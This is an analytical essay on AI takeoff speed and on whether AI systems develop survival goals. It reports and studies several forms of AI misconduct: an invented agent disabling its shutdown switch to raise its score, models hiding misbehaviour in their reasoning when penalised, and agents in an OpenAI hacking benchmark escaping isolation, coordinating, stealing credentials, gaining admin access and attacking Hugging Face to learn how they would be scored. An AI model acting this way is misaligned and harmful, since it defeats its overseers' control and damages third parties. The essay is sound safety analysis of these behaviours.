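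Neither scale is a natural measure of ability. *General capability* compares Epoch AI's index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 need not be the same increase in intelligence as the step from 115 to 130. A straight line on the index is therefore weak evidence that ability itself rose evenly. But the choice of scale cannot explain the eleven record-holders. Companies built and sold a long series of systems, each somewhat better than the last, even if the size of each improvement is uncertain.

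### Tests that models mastered within months

Scores on some individual benchmarks have risen far more abruptly. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of small interactive puzzles that come without instructions, and people can solve all of them. According to the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, the best model scored 0.5% when the test came out in March 2026. Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra reached 62.7% in September. QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) that the best score on FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch AI's hardest set of mathematics problems, rose from about 5% in July 2025 to 97.6% in September 2026.

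Steady improvement can produce a leap like this on any test with a minimum and a maximum score. Suppose all the questions are equally hard, and each month a model gains one unit of ability, which multiplies its odds of a right answer by about 2.7. Its monthly scores might then be 2%, 5%, 12%, 27%, 50%, 73%, 88%, 95% and 98%. The score rises by 46 points in the middle two months, from 27% to 73%, but by only 3 points in the last month.

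We can convert the real scores into the same units, in which 0 stands for a score of 50%.

| Benchmark and date | Best score | Units of ability |
|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-3, March 2026 | 0.5% | −5.3 |
| ARC-AGI-3, July 2026 | 30.2% | −0.8 |
| ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | 62.7% | 0.5 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, July 2025 | 5% | −2.9 |
| FrontierMath Tier 4, September 2026 | 97.6% | 3.7 |

On ARC-AGI-3, the best model gained about 4.5 units in roughly four months and 1.4 in the next six weeks, or about one unit a month in both periods. Three data points are too few to prove that progress was steady, and an ARC-AGI-3 score isn't a simple count of right answers. But the raw scores fit a steady rise as well as they fit the leap they appear to show.

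Benchmark designers add to the effect by choosing tasks that current models fail. Models may have been improving at these tasks for years, but scores on the new benchmark start near zero and show none of that progress.

Changes in how models were tested make the two leaps harder to interpret. Epoch AI revised FrontierMath in June 2026 after finding errors that affected 42% of its problems, and the later score is on 43 corrected Tier 4 problems rather than the original 50. A correct solution gets no credit if the official answer is wrong, so the early scores may have been too low. On the same day that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3, it scored 99.9% when run with software that included OpenAI's own tools for managing the model's context. The ARC Prize Foundation treats the lower score as the fair comparison with other models.

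Jumps in scores can still matter to users. Suppose a job has 20 steps that must all succeed. A model that gets each step right 90% of the time finishes the job 12% of the time. At 99% per step, it finishes 82% of the time. A customer who needs the whole job done would see a nearly useless product become a good one after a modest gain in accuracy. Usefulness, which is what Christiano's prediction is about, can therefore jump while the underlying skill rises smoothly, and only evidence about usefulness itself can show whether it has.

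### Revenue, software and world output

The amount customers pay is one such measure, though the available figures are poor. AI companies usually quote annualised revenue, which scales up a recent month or quarter to a full year, and none of the figures here comes from audited accounts. OpenAI's finance chief put the company's annualised revenue at over $20 billion in 2025, up from $6 billion in 2024. In September 2026, Axios cited unnamed sources who put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion. Reuters had reported in August, from a single source, that Anthropic's exceeded $65 billion.

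If these numbers are roughly right, OpenAI's revenue grew 3.3-fold in one year and about 3.5-fold in the next, which is very fast but shows no break in the trend. *METR Time Horizons* gives a higher rate for AI companies, about tenfold a year. It describes the similar growth rates of time horizons and the effective computation behind AI models as a bit suspicious, but probably a coincidence. The leading companies' combined revenue did seem to be accelerating in the spring of 2026. Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, attributes this to Anthropic and thinks its growth might slow now that it has caught up with OpenAI.

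Yudkowsky objects that a gradual takeoff requires many partly general systems of great economic value before a fully general one appears. Two companies together take in well over $100 billion a year, which suggests that such systems exist.

But revenue reflects what buyers expect from a product as well as what they get. Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%, with no corresponding rise in downloads (MIT Sloan, *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, 2026). Programmers still have to decide what to build, test it and persuade people to use it.

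This makes it more likely that usefulness will grow gradually, but it also makes gradual growth weaker evidence about the technology. If other work holds back the effects of better AI, customers would benefit slowly even from a sudden gain in ability. Christiano could then be right that usefulness grows gradually, but for a reason that has little to do with what developers select for.

Christiano's four-year doubling test has no result yet. World output is more than $100 trillion a year and is growing around 3% a year, far below the 19% needed to double in four years. The reported revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic together is about 0.1% of world output.

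In the invented economy of *a slow takeoff might still look fast*, the AI part grew tenfold a year, too fast for the takeoff to count as slow. To find the highest growth rate that would have counted as slow, suppose the rest of the economy stays at 100 and the AI part, *A*, multiplies by *g* each year. Output first doubles within a year when *A* × *g* + 100 equals 2 × (*A* + 100), so *A* is 100 / (*g* − 2) at the start of that year. For the takeoff to count as slow, output must already have doubled over the four years before that. Total output was barely above 100 four years earlier, so *A* must have reached at least about 100, which requires *g* to be no more than about 3. If the rest of the economy grows by 3% a year, the limit rises to about 3.2.

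OpenAI's revenue has been growing slightly faster than this limit. If the whole AI part of the economy grew at that pace until it dominated world output, the takeoff would narrowly count as fast, even without a break in the trend. This is only an illustration, since growth usually slows as companies get larger, and revenue leaves out what customers gain from AI. But the result of Christiano's test could depend on whether AI revenue triples or quadruples each year, which has nothing to do with whether selection for usefulness prevents jumps.

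### A change of target in 2024

Christiano expected the target of selection to shift within single training runs but not across AI development as a whole. But something that looks much like a field-wide shift happened in 2024.

In September of that year OpenAI released o1-preview and o1-mini, the first reasoning models. These models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Developers train them with reinforcement learning on problems whose results a program can check, such as problems in mathematics and programming. Other companies soon followed. In October 2025, Bengio, Clare and Prunkl wrote in *AI is advancing far faster than our annual report can track* that developers of all major general-purpose models used reinforcement learning to improve reasoning.

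Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested whether progress had sped up on four measures: the Epoch Capabilities Index, METR's time horizon, an index of mathematics benchmarks, and WeirdML V2, a set of machine-learning programming tasks. It fitted eight kinds of curve to each measure, from a straight line to one that reaches infinity at a finite date, and checked how well each curve predicted scores over the following six months.

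For three of the four measures, the best fit was two straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for all other models. Reasoning models started higher and improved two to three times as fast. Several accelerating curves fit individual measures almost as well, so the exact shape of the trend is uncertain.

Unlike the other measures, WeirdML V2 showed no acceleration, and a single straight line fitted it best. The benchmark gives models only five attempts to submit working code and doesn't let them use outside tools. Epoch AI suggests that developers hadn't focused their reinforcement learning on such conditions. The other three measures lean heavily on programming and mathematics, which developers had targeted and can check automatically. This fits a changed target, which we would expect to speed up progress on what training now rewards and leave the pace elsewhere as it was. But the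 contrast rests on one benchmark, with only about a year of results from before the change.

Two DeepSeek models give a rough idea of how much reasoning training improved capabilities. DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and, 25 days later, DeepSeek-R1, which it made by training the same base model to reason. On the Capabilities Index, V3 scores 133.1 and R1 scores 139.7. Models without reasoning training were improving by about 6 points a year, so the gain of 6.6 points equals about 13 months of progress. In December 2024, OpenAI's o1 was 7.5 points ahead of the best model without reasoning training, or about 15 months.

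In Alexander's terms, this was an overhang. A comparatively small change in training could make existing models reason much better, but developers hadn't yet learned how to reward better reasoning. Bengio and his co-authors likewise observe that the gains came largely without bigger training runs.

The dates don't fit perfectly. Epoch AI dates the acceleration of its index to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a smaller acceleration of 40% in METR's time horizon to October. The April date may be misleading, because Epoch AI looked for a single breakpoint and acknowledges that a real acceleration might be more continuous. Developers also began to use more computation for each answer around the same time, so reinforcement learning probably didn't cause all of the acceleration.

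In 2024 developers found a better way to train models to reason well, and the quantity that training rewarded changed across the whole field within about a year. A defender of Christiano could say that the target stayed the same, because developers had always wanted models that reason well. That is true of their aims, but gradient descent optimizes only the rewarded quantity. Ngo had warned of such a change when he wrote about capabilities misspecification, and Christiano's original argument was too confident on this point.

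But Christiano was largely right about the size of the effect. The old objective, predicting human text and pleasing the people who rated the answers, had already produced models that could reason to some extent, so a better objective added roughly a year of progress at once and made later progress faster. Apes had supposedly gone millions of years without being selected for skill at science and technology, which left far more to gain. The larger risk of a jump may be in work that developers still have no good way to reward, such as law or management. A reliable way to score such work could bring a second step like the one in 2024, and possibly a bigger one.

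### AI systems in AI research

AI companies have started to measure how much of the work of improving AI their own systems do.

Anthropic divided the work of building its models into 378 kinds of task and had Claude rate how much of each it does, from 0 to 5. According to Globaia, the share of the work that Claude leads, with a person approving the result, was 1% in March 2026, then rose month by month to 3%, 12%, 14%, 22% and, in August, 26%. None of the work was fully automated. Claude's ratings matched staff members' ratings exactly 59% of the time, while two staff members rating the same task agreed only 35% of the time. The share counts only tasks above a fixed level, so, like a benchmark score, it can rise quickly while Claude's contribution grows steadily.

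In September 2026, OpenAI announced in *Research acceleration* that, by its own measurements, it had built an "automated research intern", which can do well-defined tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days. People still set the priorities and had to step in on more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks.

An AI system can lead a quarter of a company's research without speeding up the company's progress. The best evidence on pace comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), a small team spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's internal data, including scores for unreleased models, and interviewed roughly 15 employees.

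On Anthropic's own version of the Capabilities Index, its models gained about 15 points a year before October 2025 and have gained about 29 a year since. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* quotes an estimate that the new rate is 1.9 times the earlier one (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that training computation didn't start growing faster and so can't explain the change. It tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to the use of AI.

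These numbers are provisional. According to Lorica, the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it drops to 1.4 with models from other companies included. METR sees two possible reasons for the drop. Anthropic may have been behind its rivals in 2025 and partly caught up, or other companies may have tuned their earlier models more closely to these benchmarks, which would make 1.4 too low. Most of the tasks are again ones that a program can check. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) also reports METR's caution that the earlier period may have been unusually slow.

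Anthropic also removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, because that evidence could help other developers. Outsiders therefore have to trust METR's judgement. METR doesn't accept payment for its evaluations, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*, but AI companies give it access and let it use their models for free. Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public, which gave it a reason to make its progress look fast, yet METR thought the company's public risk report had understated the acceleration. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) judged the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's July models to be low but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

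In informal polls, employees who used Anthropic's best internal model gave much higher figures for their own work, estimating on average that it made them about 12 times as productive. METR considers these answers very weak evidence, but even if they were accurate, they could be consistent with a doubling for the company as a whole. If half of a project's time goes into work that AI makes 12 times as fast, and the other half into waiting for training runs, the project takes 54% as long as before, which makes it about 1.8 times as fast.

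Other evidence on individual productivity is hard to use. Anthropic reported that its staff merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. Kwa (2026) argues that, if the code is as good as before, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone more than doubled researchers' output, though some of his colleagues at METR disagree. METR (2026) found that a growing number of developers were refusing to take part in its experiment because they didn't want to work without AI, which probably biased its estimate of the benefit downwards.

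### A step, a faster pace or a loop

The faster progress at Anthropic could mean three things. A single better model may have raised scores once, after which the old pace resumed. The pace may have doubled and stayed at that level. Or each gain may speed up the next, so that the pace keeps rising. AI development would have started to accelerate itself only in the third case.

Zvi argues in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the unreleased models rule out the first reading, a one-time jump. The public models alone would fit a single step at Claude Mythos with no other change in pace, but the newer internal models lie above that line too. Globaia reports that three writers for the group Scheme disagree. They think a one-time jump fits the data as well as a feedback loop does, and that a single larger training run might explain the jump. There are only a few internal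 models, and Anthropic keeps their training details secret, so they aren't enough to resolve the disagreement.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) approach the question through elasticities, which measure the percentage by which one thing changes when another changes by 1%. Suppose that better AI models raise research output, and that more research improves the models. The product of the elasticities around this loop gives the size of each further improvement relative to the one before. If the product is 0.5, a 10% gain from outside the loop brings another 5%, then 2.5%, and so on, and the total approaches 20%. If the product is above 1, each round is larger than the last and the growth sustains itself.

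In a rough calculation, Cunningham and his co-authors find that the feedback isn't yet strong enough to sustain itself, though it seems to be getting stronger. Cunningham also worked on METR's assessment, and the two results are compatible. In the simple example above, a product of about 0.4 would already multiply outside progress by 1.7, so AI can speed up AI research a good deal without an explosion. Cunningham and his co-authors also consider that systems may get better at research benchmarks without improving at the broader range of work the economy needs.

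Alexander couldn't see how AI progress could die out like the reaction in Yudkowsky's nuclear pile. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that it might because further progress gets harder. Its model compares the strength of the feedback with how fast research gets harder. If difficulty rises faster, each improvement leads to a smaller one, but if the feedback is stronger, improvements compound.

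In this model, AI development can cross the threshold before anyone notices an acceleration, and progress can also be rapid without crossing it. A smooth curve therefore doesn't rule out that the threshold has been crossed. Christiano would still be right that AI that is mediocre at research comes before AI that is great at it, but the transition between them could matter far more than a graph would suggest.

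Forecasters did not predict the recent speed-up, which is a problem for the view that AI progress is a smooth trend. In August 2026, even the most bullish author at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, gave less than a 4% chance to a pace as fast as the one METR reported in November. The group then put METR's estimate into its own model and calculated that AI alone was speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.7. All six of its authors now expect an AI system to match the best human AI researchers sometime in 2027, unless someone deliberately slows development down.

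Results from 2027 should help show whether AI progress has settled at a faster pace or keeps accelerating because each gain speeds up the next. If the pace of October 2026 holds, 2027 will bring about two years of progress at the earlier rate, or roughly 30 points on Anthropic's version of the index. If progress keeps accelerating, the AI Futures model projects four to five years of progress at the earlier rate, or about 60 to 75 points.

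## Whether machines built for work acquire survival goals

Knowing how capable a machine is doesn't tell us what it will try to do. Many people expect an intelligent machine to protect itself and compete for power, because the most intelligent animals they know do both. In *Don't Fear the Terminator*, a 2019 article in Scientific American, the neuroscientist Anthony Zador and Yann LeCun argued that people who expect this mistake a result of primate evolution for a feature of intelligence itself.

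### Intelligence without a drive to dominate

Zador and LeCun define intelligence as the ability to acquire and use knowledge and skills in pursuit of a goal, which has to come from somewhere else. They compare intelligence to horns, which can help an animal win a fight but don't make it want to fight. Among the ancestors of humans, intelligence helped individuals rise in rank and have more offspring, so people find it hard to separate intelligence from ambition. The survival instinct is much older, and even the simplest animals have it. Zador and LeCun conclude that AI systems never needed this instinct, because they did not go through natural selection, and can serve whatever goals people give them.

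Zador and LeCun infer from other intelligent animals that the urge to dominate is linked more to testosterone than to intelligence. Female Asian elephants live in close, cooperative groups without a clear dominance hierarchy, while males frequently fight for dominance because only the strongest get to mate. Orangutans live mostly alone, and only the males fight, competing for access to females.

This is good evidence that intelligence and dominance don't always occur together. It is much weaker evidence about self-preservation, since female elephants avoid danger too. The argument also assumes that people can give a machine exactly the goals they intend, and that a machine would protect itself only if it had an instinct to do so.

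### Survival as a means to something else

A machine might protect itself as an instrumental goal, which is a goal that a system pursues because it helps to achieve another goal. *The Coevolution and Coexistence of Humans and AI* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) summarises a 2008 argument by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro that sufficiently capable goal-directed systems may have incentives to preserve themselves and acquire resources.

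An invented example shows how this could happen without any fear of death. A system has time to translate 100 documents, and its score is the number it finishes. There is a 50% chance that its operator will switch it off after 40. If the system does nothing, it will finish 70 on average. If it can disable the switch in the time it takes to translate five documents, it will finish 95. A system that chooses the plan with the highest expected score will disable the switch.

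The incentive to keep running disappears when the task ends, because the system gains nothing by running after the last document. The developer could also remove it earlier by giving full marks whenever an operator switches the system off. Leaving the switch alone would then score 100, and disabling it would score 95. But the developer has to think of this in advance. And if a shutdown scored higher than finishing the work, the system would have a reason to provoke one.

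Omohundro's argument applies only to systems that compare plans by their results and know enough about their situation to foresee a shutdown. A model that answers a single question hardly does either. Agents that work on a task for days do both more, and companies are building them because they are useful.

### Motives learned from text

A language model could also pick up self-preservation from its training text. Karpathy describes pretraining as making a model an imitator of human writing, which includes stories about machines as well as people. Zador and LeCun cite HAL, the ship's computer that turns on its crew in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, and Skynet, the defence system that starts a nuclear war in *The Terminator*, as misunderstandings of AI. But a model that learns to predict such stories learns how a threatened machine is supposed to behave, and some models could come to behave that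 way themselves.

An imitated survival motive should be less consistent than an instrumental one. It should depend on whether the situation resembles a familiar story, and might disappear if the same situation is worded differently. An instrumental motive should depend on whether a shutdown would interrupt the task, regardless of the wording. Developers can also train a model to play a character that doesn't mind being switched off, but the model's calm statements about shutdown may be imitation too, so they are weak evidence of how it would act.

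### Competition between AI systems

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) argues that machines are also subject to natural selection. The biologist Richard Lewontin identified three conditions for natural selection, none of which requires DNA: individuals differ, later versions resemble earlier ones, and some variants spread faster than others. AI systems differ in their goals and abilities, developers reuse the designs and data of earlier systems, and customers adopt some systems more widely than others.

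Self-preservation could spread this way even if no system had survival as a goal. Hendrycks imagines two AI systems, one easy to deactivate and one so tightly integrated into daily operations that removing it would cause trouble. People are more likely to deactivate the first, so the second kind becomes more common. He expects competition to favour weak moral constraints for a similar reason. A system told "don't get caught breaking the law" has more options than one told never to break it, and will sometimes earn its owner more.

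When Lewontin's conditions hold, some traits will spread, but the conditions don't determine which ones. Dogs meet all three, and people bred them to be good company. One of Hendrycks' own examples, the history of web browsers, also suggests that customers can abandon a product despite its maker's attempts to entrench it. Microsoft stopped users from removing Internet Explorer, but people moved to better browsers anyway, and the company issued its final version in 2022. As long as people choose which AI systems survive, selection should mostly favour systems that people like.

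Hendrycks gives two answers to this. The first is that people reward whatever looks useful, and a system that knows more than its users can look useful by telling them what they want to hear. The second is that people may make fewer of the choices over time, as companies hand decisions to AI systems and those systems help to build their successors. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) is more cautious, and says only that replacing agents according to their performance could become a more relevant pressure in future. It also points out that evolutionary pressures arguably help to explain why people care for their young, so selection need not produce only selfish behaviour.

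The speed of any such process depends on how long an AI generation lasts. Hendrycks imagines several generations passing within minutes, and millions or billions within a human lifetime. Lo and Zhao count one cycle of training and deployment as a generation, which currently takes three months to a year.

Suppose that in each cycle customers drop 20% of the copies of an easily removed system, but only 10% of the copies of a harder-to-remove one. If the second system starts with 1% of all copies, it needs about 39 cycles to reach half. That is roughly ten years with three-month cycles, which would give developers time to notice and respond. With one-minute cycles, it would take less than 40 minutes.

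### A model in which people respond

In 1863 the writer Samuel Butler suggested that machines would treat people kindly because the machines depended on people for their existence. Lo and Zhao examine this idea with a mathematical model of selection among AI systems.

In the model, each copy of an AI system is either aligned, spending some of its resources on a service to people, or self-directed, putting everything into making more copies. Copies in the same lineage share weights and infrastructure, so one failure can hit all of them at once. People then restore some of the copies, preferring aligned ones, and the lineage may be able to restore others without help. Selection favours whichever mixture of behaviours makes a lineage grow fastest over many cycles.

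Dependence on people isn't enough to favour alignment, because if one lineage of AI systems helps humanity to prosper, rival lineages benefit just as much. If people restore copies without regard to how they behaved, selection favours no alignment at all. At the other extreme, it favours full alignment if people reward aligned copies enough in normal times to offset what those copies lose by helping.

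Between these extremes, helping people works like insurance. A lineage gives up a little growth in each normal cycle and is more likely to recover after a failure. When people offer restoration but no other reward, the share of aligned behaviour that selection favours is

*p*/*c* − (1 − *p*)(1 − *s*)/*r* − (1 − *p*)*h*/*r*

with anything below 0 counting as 0 and anything above 1 as 1. Here *p* is the chance of a shared failure in each cycle, and *c* is the fraction of a copy's resources that helping uses up. People restore an aligned copy with probability *s* and a self-directed one with probability 1 − *s*, and *r* is the difference between the two, 2*s* − 1. Finally, *h* is the lineage's capacity to restore itself, as a fraction of people's capacity to restore it.

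The table applies the formula to a lineage with a 2% chance of failure per cycle, for which helping uses up 5% of resources.

| People's accuracy (*s*) | Lineage's capacity to restore itself (*h*) | Aligned share that selection favours |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 40% |
| 90% | 0 | 28% |
| 90% | 20% | 3% |
| 75% | 0 | 0 |
| 100% | 50% | 0 |

Even if people judge perfectly, selection favours aligned behaviour less than half the time in this example. It favours no aligned behaviour once the lineage can restore itself about 41% as well as people can.

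Lo and Zhao also find that the conditions for alignment can weaken over time. Telling helpful systems from unhelpful ones takes effort, and since everyone benefits, each person is tempted to leave it to others. A growing AI population can also leave too little human help for each system. The remaining alignment may not be enough to prevent human decline. But if AI systems can't restore themselves at all, human decline weakens them too, and under the model's assumptions they never drive the human population to zero.

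Punishment is a limited safeguard. In *Apocalypse AI*, Shermer (2017) quotes the reassurance that a machine that wants anything will face rewards and punishments, including from us for bad behaviour. In Lo and Zhao's model, a penalty has to be strong enough to discourage self-directed behaviour. But when people judge imperfectly, a very strong penalty can increase what a system gains by faking compliance or evading control.

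These results follow from assumptions rather than observations of real AI systems. Lo and Zhao assume that self-directed copies exist and that they harm people. Their model shows when such behaviour would spread, but not how likely training is to produce it. The insurance effect also requires the copies in a lineage to choose independently, but copies of one model may well tend to choose alike. If they all make the same choice in each cycle, a mixed strategy has no advantage.

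### Selected for one thing, wanting another

Yudkowsky and Soares make a different evolutionary argument in their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They claim that AI systems may relate to their training objective as humans relate to fitness, not that machines will have primate motives.

Natural selection rewarded human ancestors only for leaving offspring, yet people enjoy ice cream and use contraception. A taste for sugar and fat used to lead people to food that kept them alive, so selection produced the taste without producing any wish to increase fitness. Once people could make new kinds of food, following that taste no longer reliably increased their fitness. In the same way, training might give an AI system preferences that lead to helpful behaviour during training but to different behaviour once the system has options it didn't have in training.

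Zador and LeCun's argument doesn't answer this, because a machine without primate drives could still have unintended preferences. Even if survival weren't one of them, almost any long-term goal would give the machine the reasons Omohundro described to protect itself and gather resources. On the podcast Clearer Thinking, Soares said that if AI systems don't care about people and use the world's resources for their own ends, people tend to die as a side effect.

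One objection is that developers, unlike evolution, can see unwanted behaviour when it appears and penalise it. *My objections to “We’re all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*, Pope's reply to an earlier version of the argument, points out that our ancestors had no ice cream, so evolution had no chance to penalise a taste for it. AI systems also learn about human values directly from their training data, whereas no early human had a concept of genetic fitness.

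*Selective breeding as an alternate analogy* compares training to breeding, in which someone with a purpose inspects each generation. A limit of this method is that selecting for one trait can change others. Guppies that researchers bred for larger brains also had smaller guts and fewer offspring, which the researchers found because they measured those traits too.

Yudkowsky and Soares doubt that developers can inspect a model well enough to predict its behaviour. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”*, their book compares a model's weights to DNA. Nobody can read a person's DNA and predict how they will behave in a wide range of conditions, and engineers understand even less about how weights produce behaviour. That leaves developers to correct the behaviour they can see, which doesn't always work. Lo and Zhao cite a 2025 study in which researchers penalised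 models for misbehaviour visible in their written reasoning. Under strong pressure, the models hid the misbehaviour instead of stopping.

This answer is most convincing for situations developers can't test, such as when a system has far more power than any before it. It is less convincing for everyday behaviour, which developers can observe in a huge number of conversations and correct repeatedly.

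Another objection is that genes shape preferences only indirectly. Evolution shaped the brain's learning process, and a person comes to like ice cream by eating it and finding it rewarding. If AI training resembles this kind of learning rather than evolution, as Byrnes also argued, a system's preferences should follow its rewards fairly closely. According to the same account of Pope's reply, Yudkowsky answers that gradient descent is blunter than natural selection, so aligning AI should be even harder. Pope isn't convinced, and neither side has measured how far training typically misses its target.

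*Unfalsifiable stories of doom* criticizes the book for making arguments that aren't rooted in evidence. That criticism is largely fair when applied to the analogy, since human evolution is one case and can't show how often training goes wrong. But the objection about rewards leaves a practical problem, because a system whose preferences follow its rewards may learn to pursue a test score when developers reward that score.

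### What the agents pursued in July 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI tested thousands of AI agents on ExploitGym, a set of hacking tasks. Each agent had to use a particular weakness in a program to retrieve a hidden piece of data. By mistake, an estimated 30 to 40% of the target programs were impossible to break into in the required way. OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another, but about 1,200 of them found a way to exchange messages. Around 700 went on to attack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

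METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that the agents were mainly trying to understand how OpenAI would score their work. Within hours, they worked out how to produce the hidden data for any task, but they wrongly believed that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained it. They attacked Hugging Face largely to look for information about the scorer.

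METR used AI to label the motives in the written reasoning of 100 agents that joined the attack during the hour with the most new participants. An agent could have several motives.

| Motive | Agents out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Access to the scorer or information about it | 97 |
| Task solutions or records of other attempts | 89 |
| Shared infrastructure or login credentials | 66 |
| Opportunistic exploration | 44 |
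| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Resetting the target program | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

Survival is not on the list, and some agents even took part in experiments that could end their own runs. One agent received a message telling it to go ahead if it accepted "permadeath". It believed its task was already lost and decided to run the experiment. Another agent removed a risky experiment from its run because it judged that the danger to its task outweighed the likely benefit. We would expect this behavior from an agent that valued its run mainly as a way to pass the test.

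Other behaviour also fits Omohundro's argument. The agents collected credentials, gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's internal systems, and saved notes in case their containers reset. These steps helped their projects whether or not any individual agent kept running.

But the agents often shared discoveries that didn't help with their own tasks, and some gave up what chance they had of passing so that others could learn about the scorer. One researcher told METR that the agents' training had included collaboration in certain cases, which could explain this behavior, but METR didn't investigate. The agents may also have been imitating people. One wrote that its "gut" was against giving up its remaining budget, then decided that fairness required it to do so. We can't tell whether anything like a gut feeling affected the decision or whether the agent was only using human language.

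Zador and LeCun were right that intelligence can exist without an obvious drive to survive, but they expected machines to remain under human command. Many of these agents recognised that the attack was outside their task, but ethical concerns rarely stopped them. METR found no agent that tried to alert a person. An agent can do serious damage in pursuit of a test score without any wish to live or dominate.

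The incident was a poor test of whether agents would fight to survive, because submitting an answer normally ended an agent's run. About 95% of the agents involved were copies of one unreleased research model, so other models might behave differently. OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents, but METR studied only those that had used the message board. METR relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models known to have taken part, to read the agents' very long records, and it had no time to check the motive labels carefully. It did not investigate how training had produced the behaviour or whether the agents would have done worse things in other circumstances.

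Experiments have found that some models resist shutdown. But a model that resists during an unfinished task could be doing so to finish the task, or imitating its training data, without having a general drive to survive. A more direct test would give an agent a chance to keep running after its task had ended, when survival could no longer improve its score.
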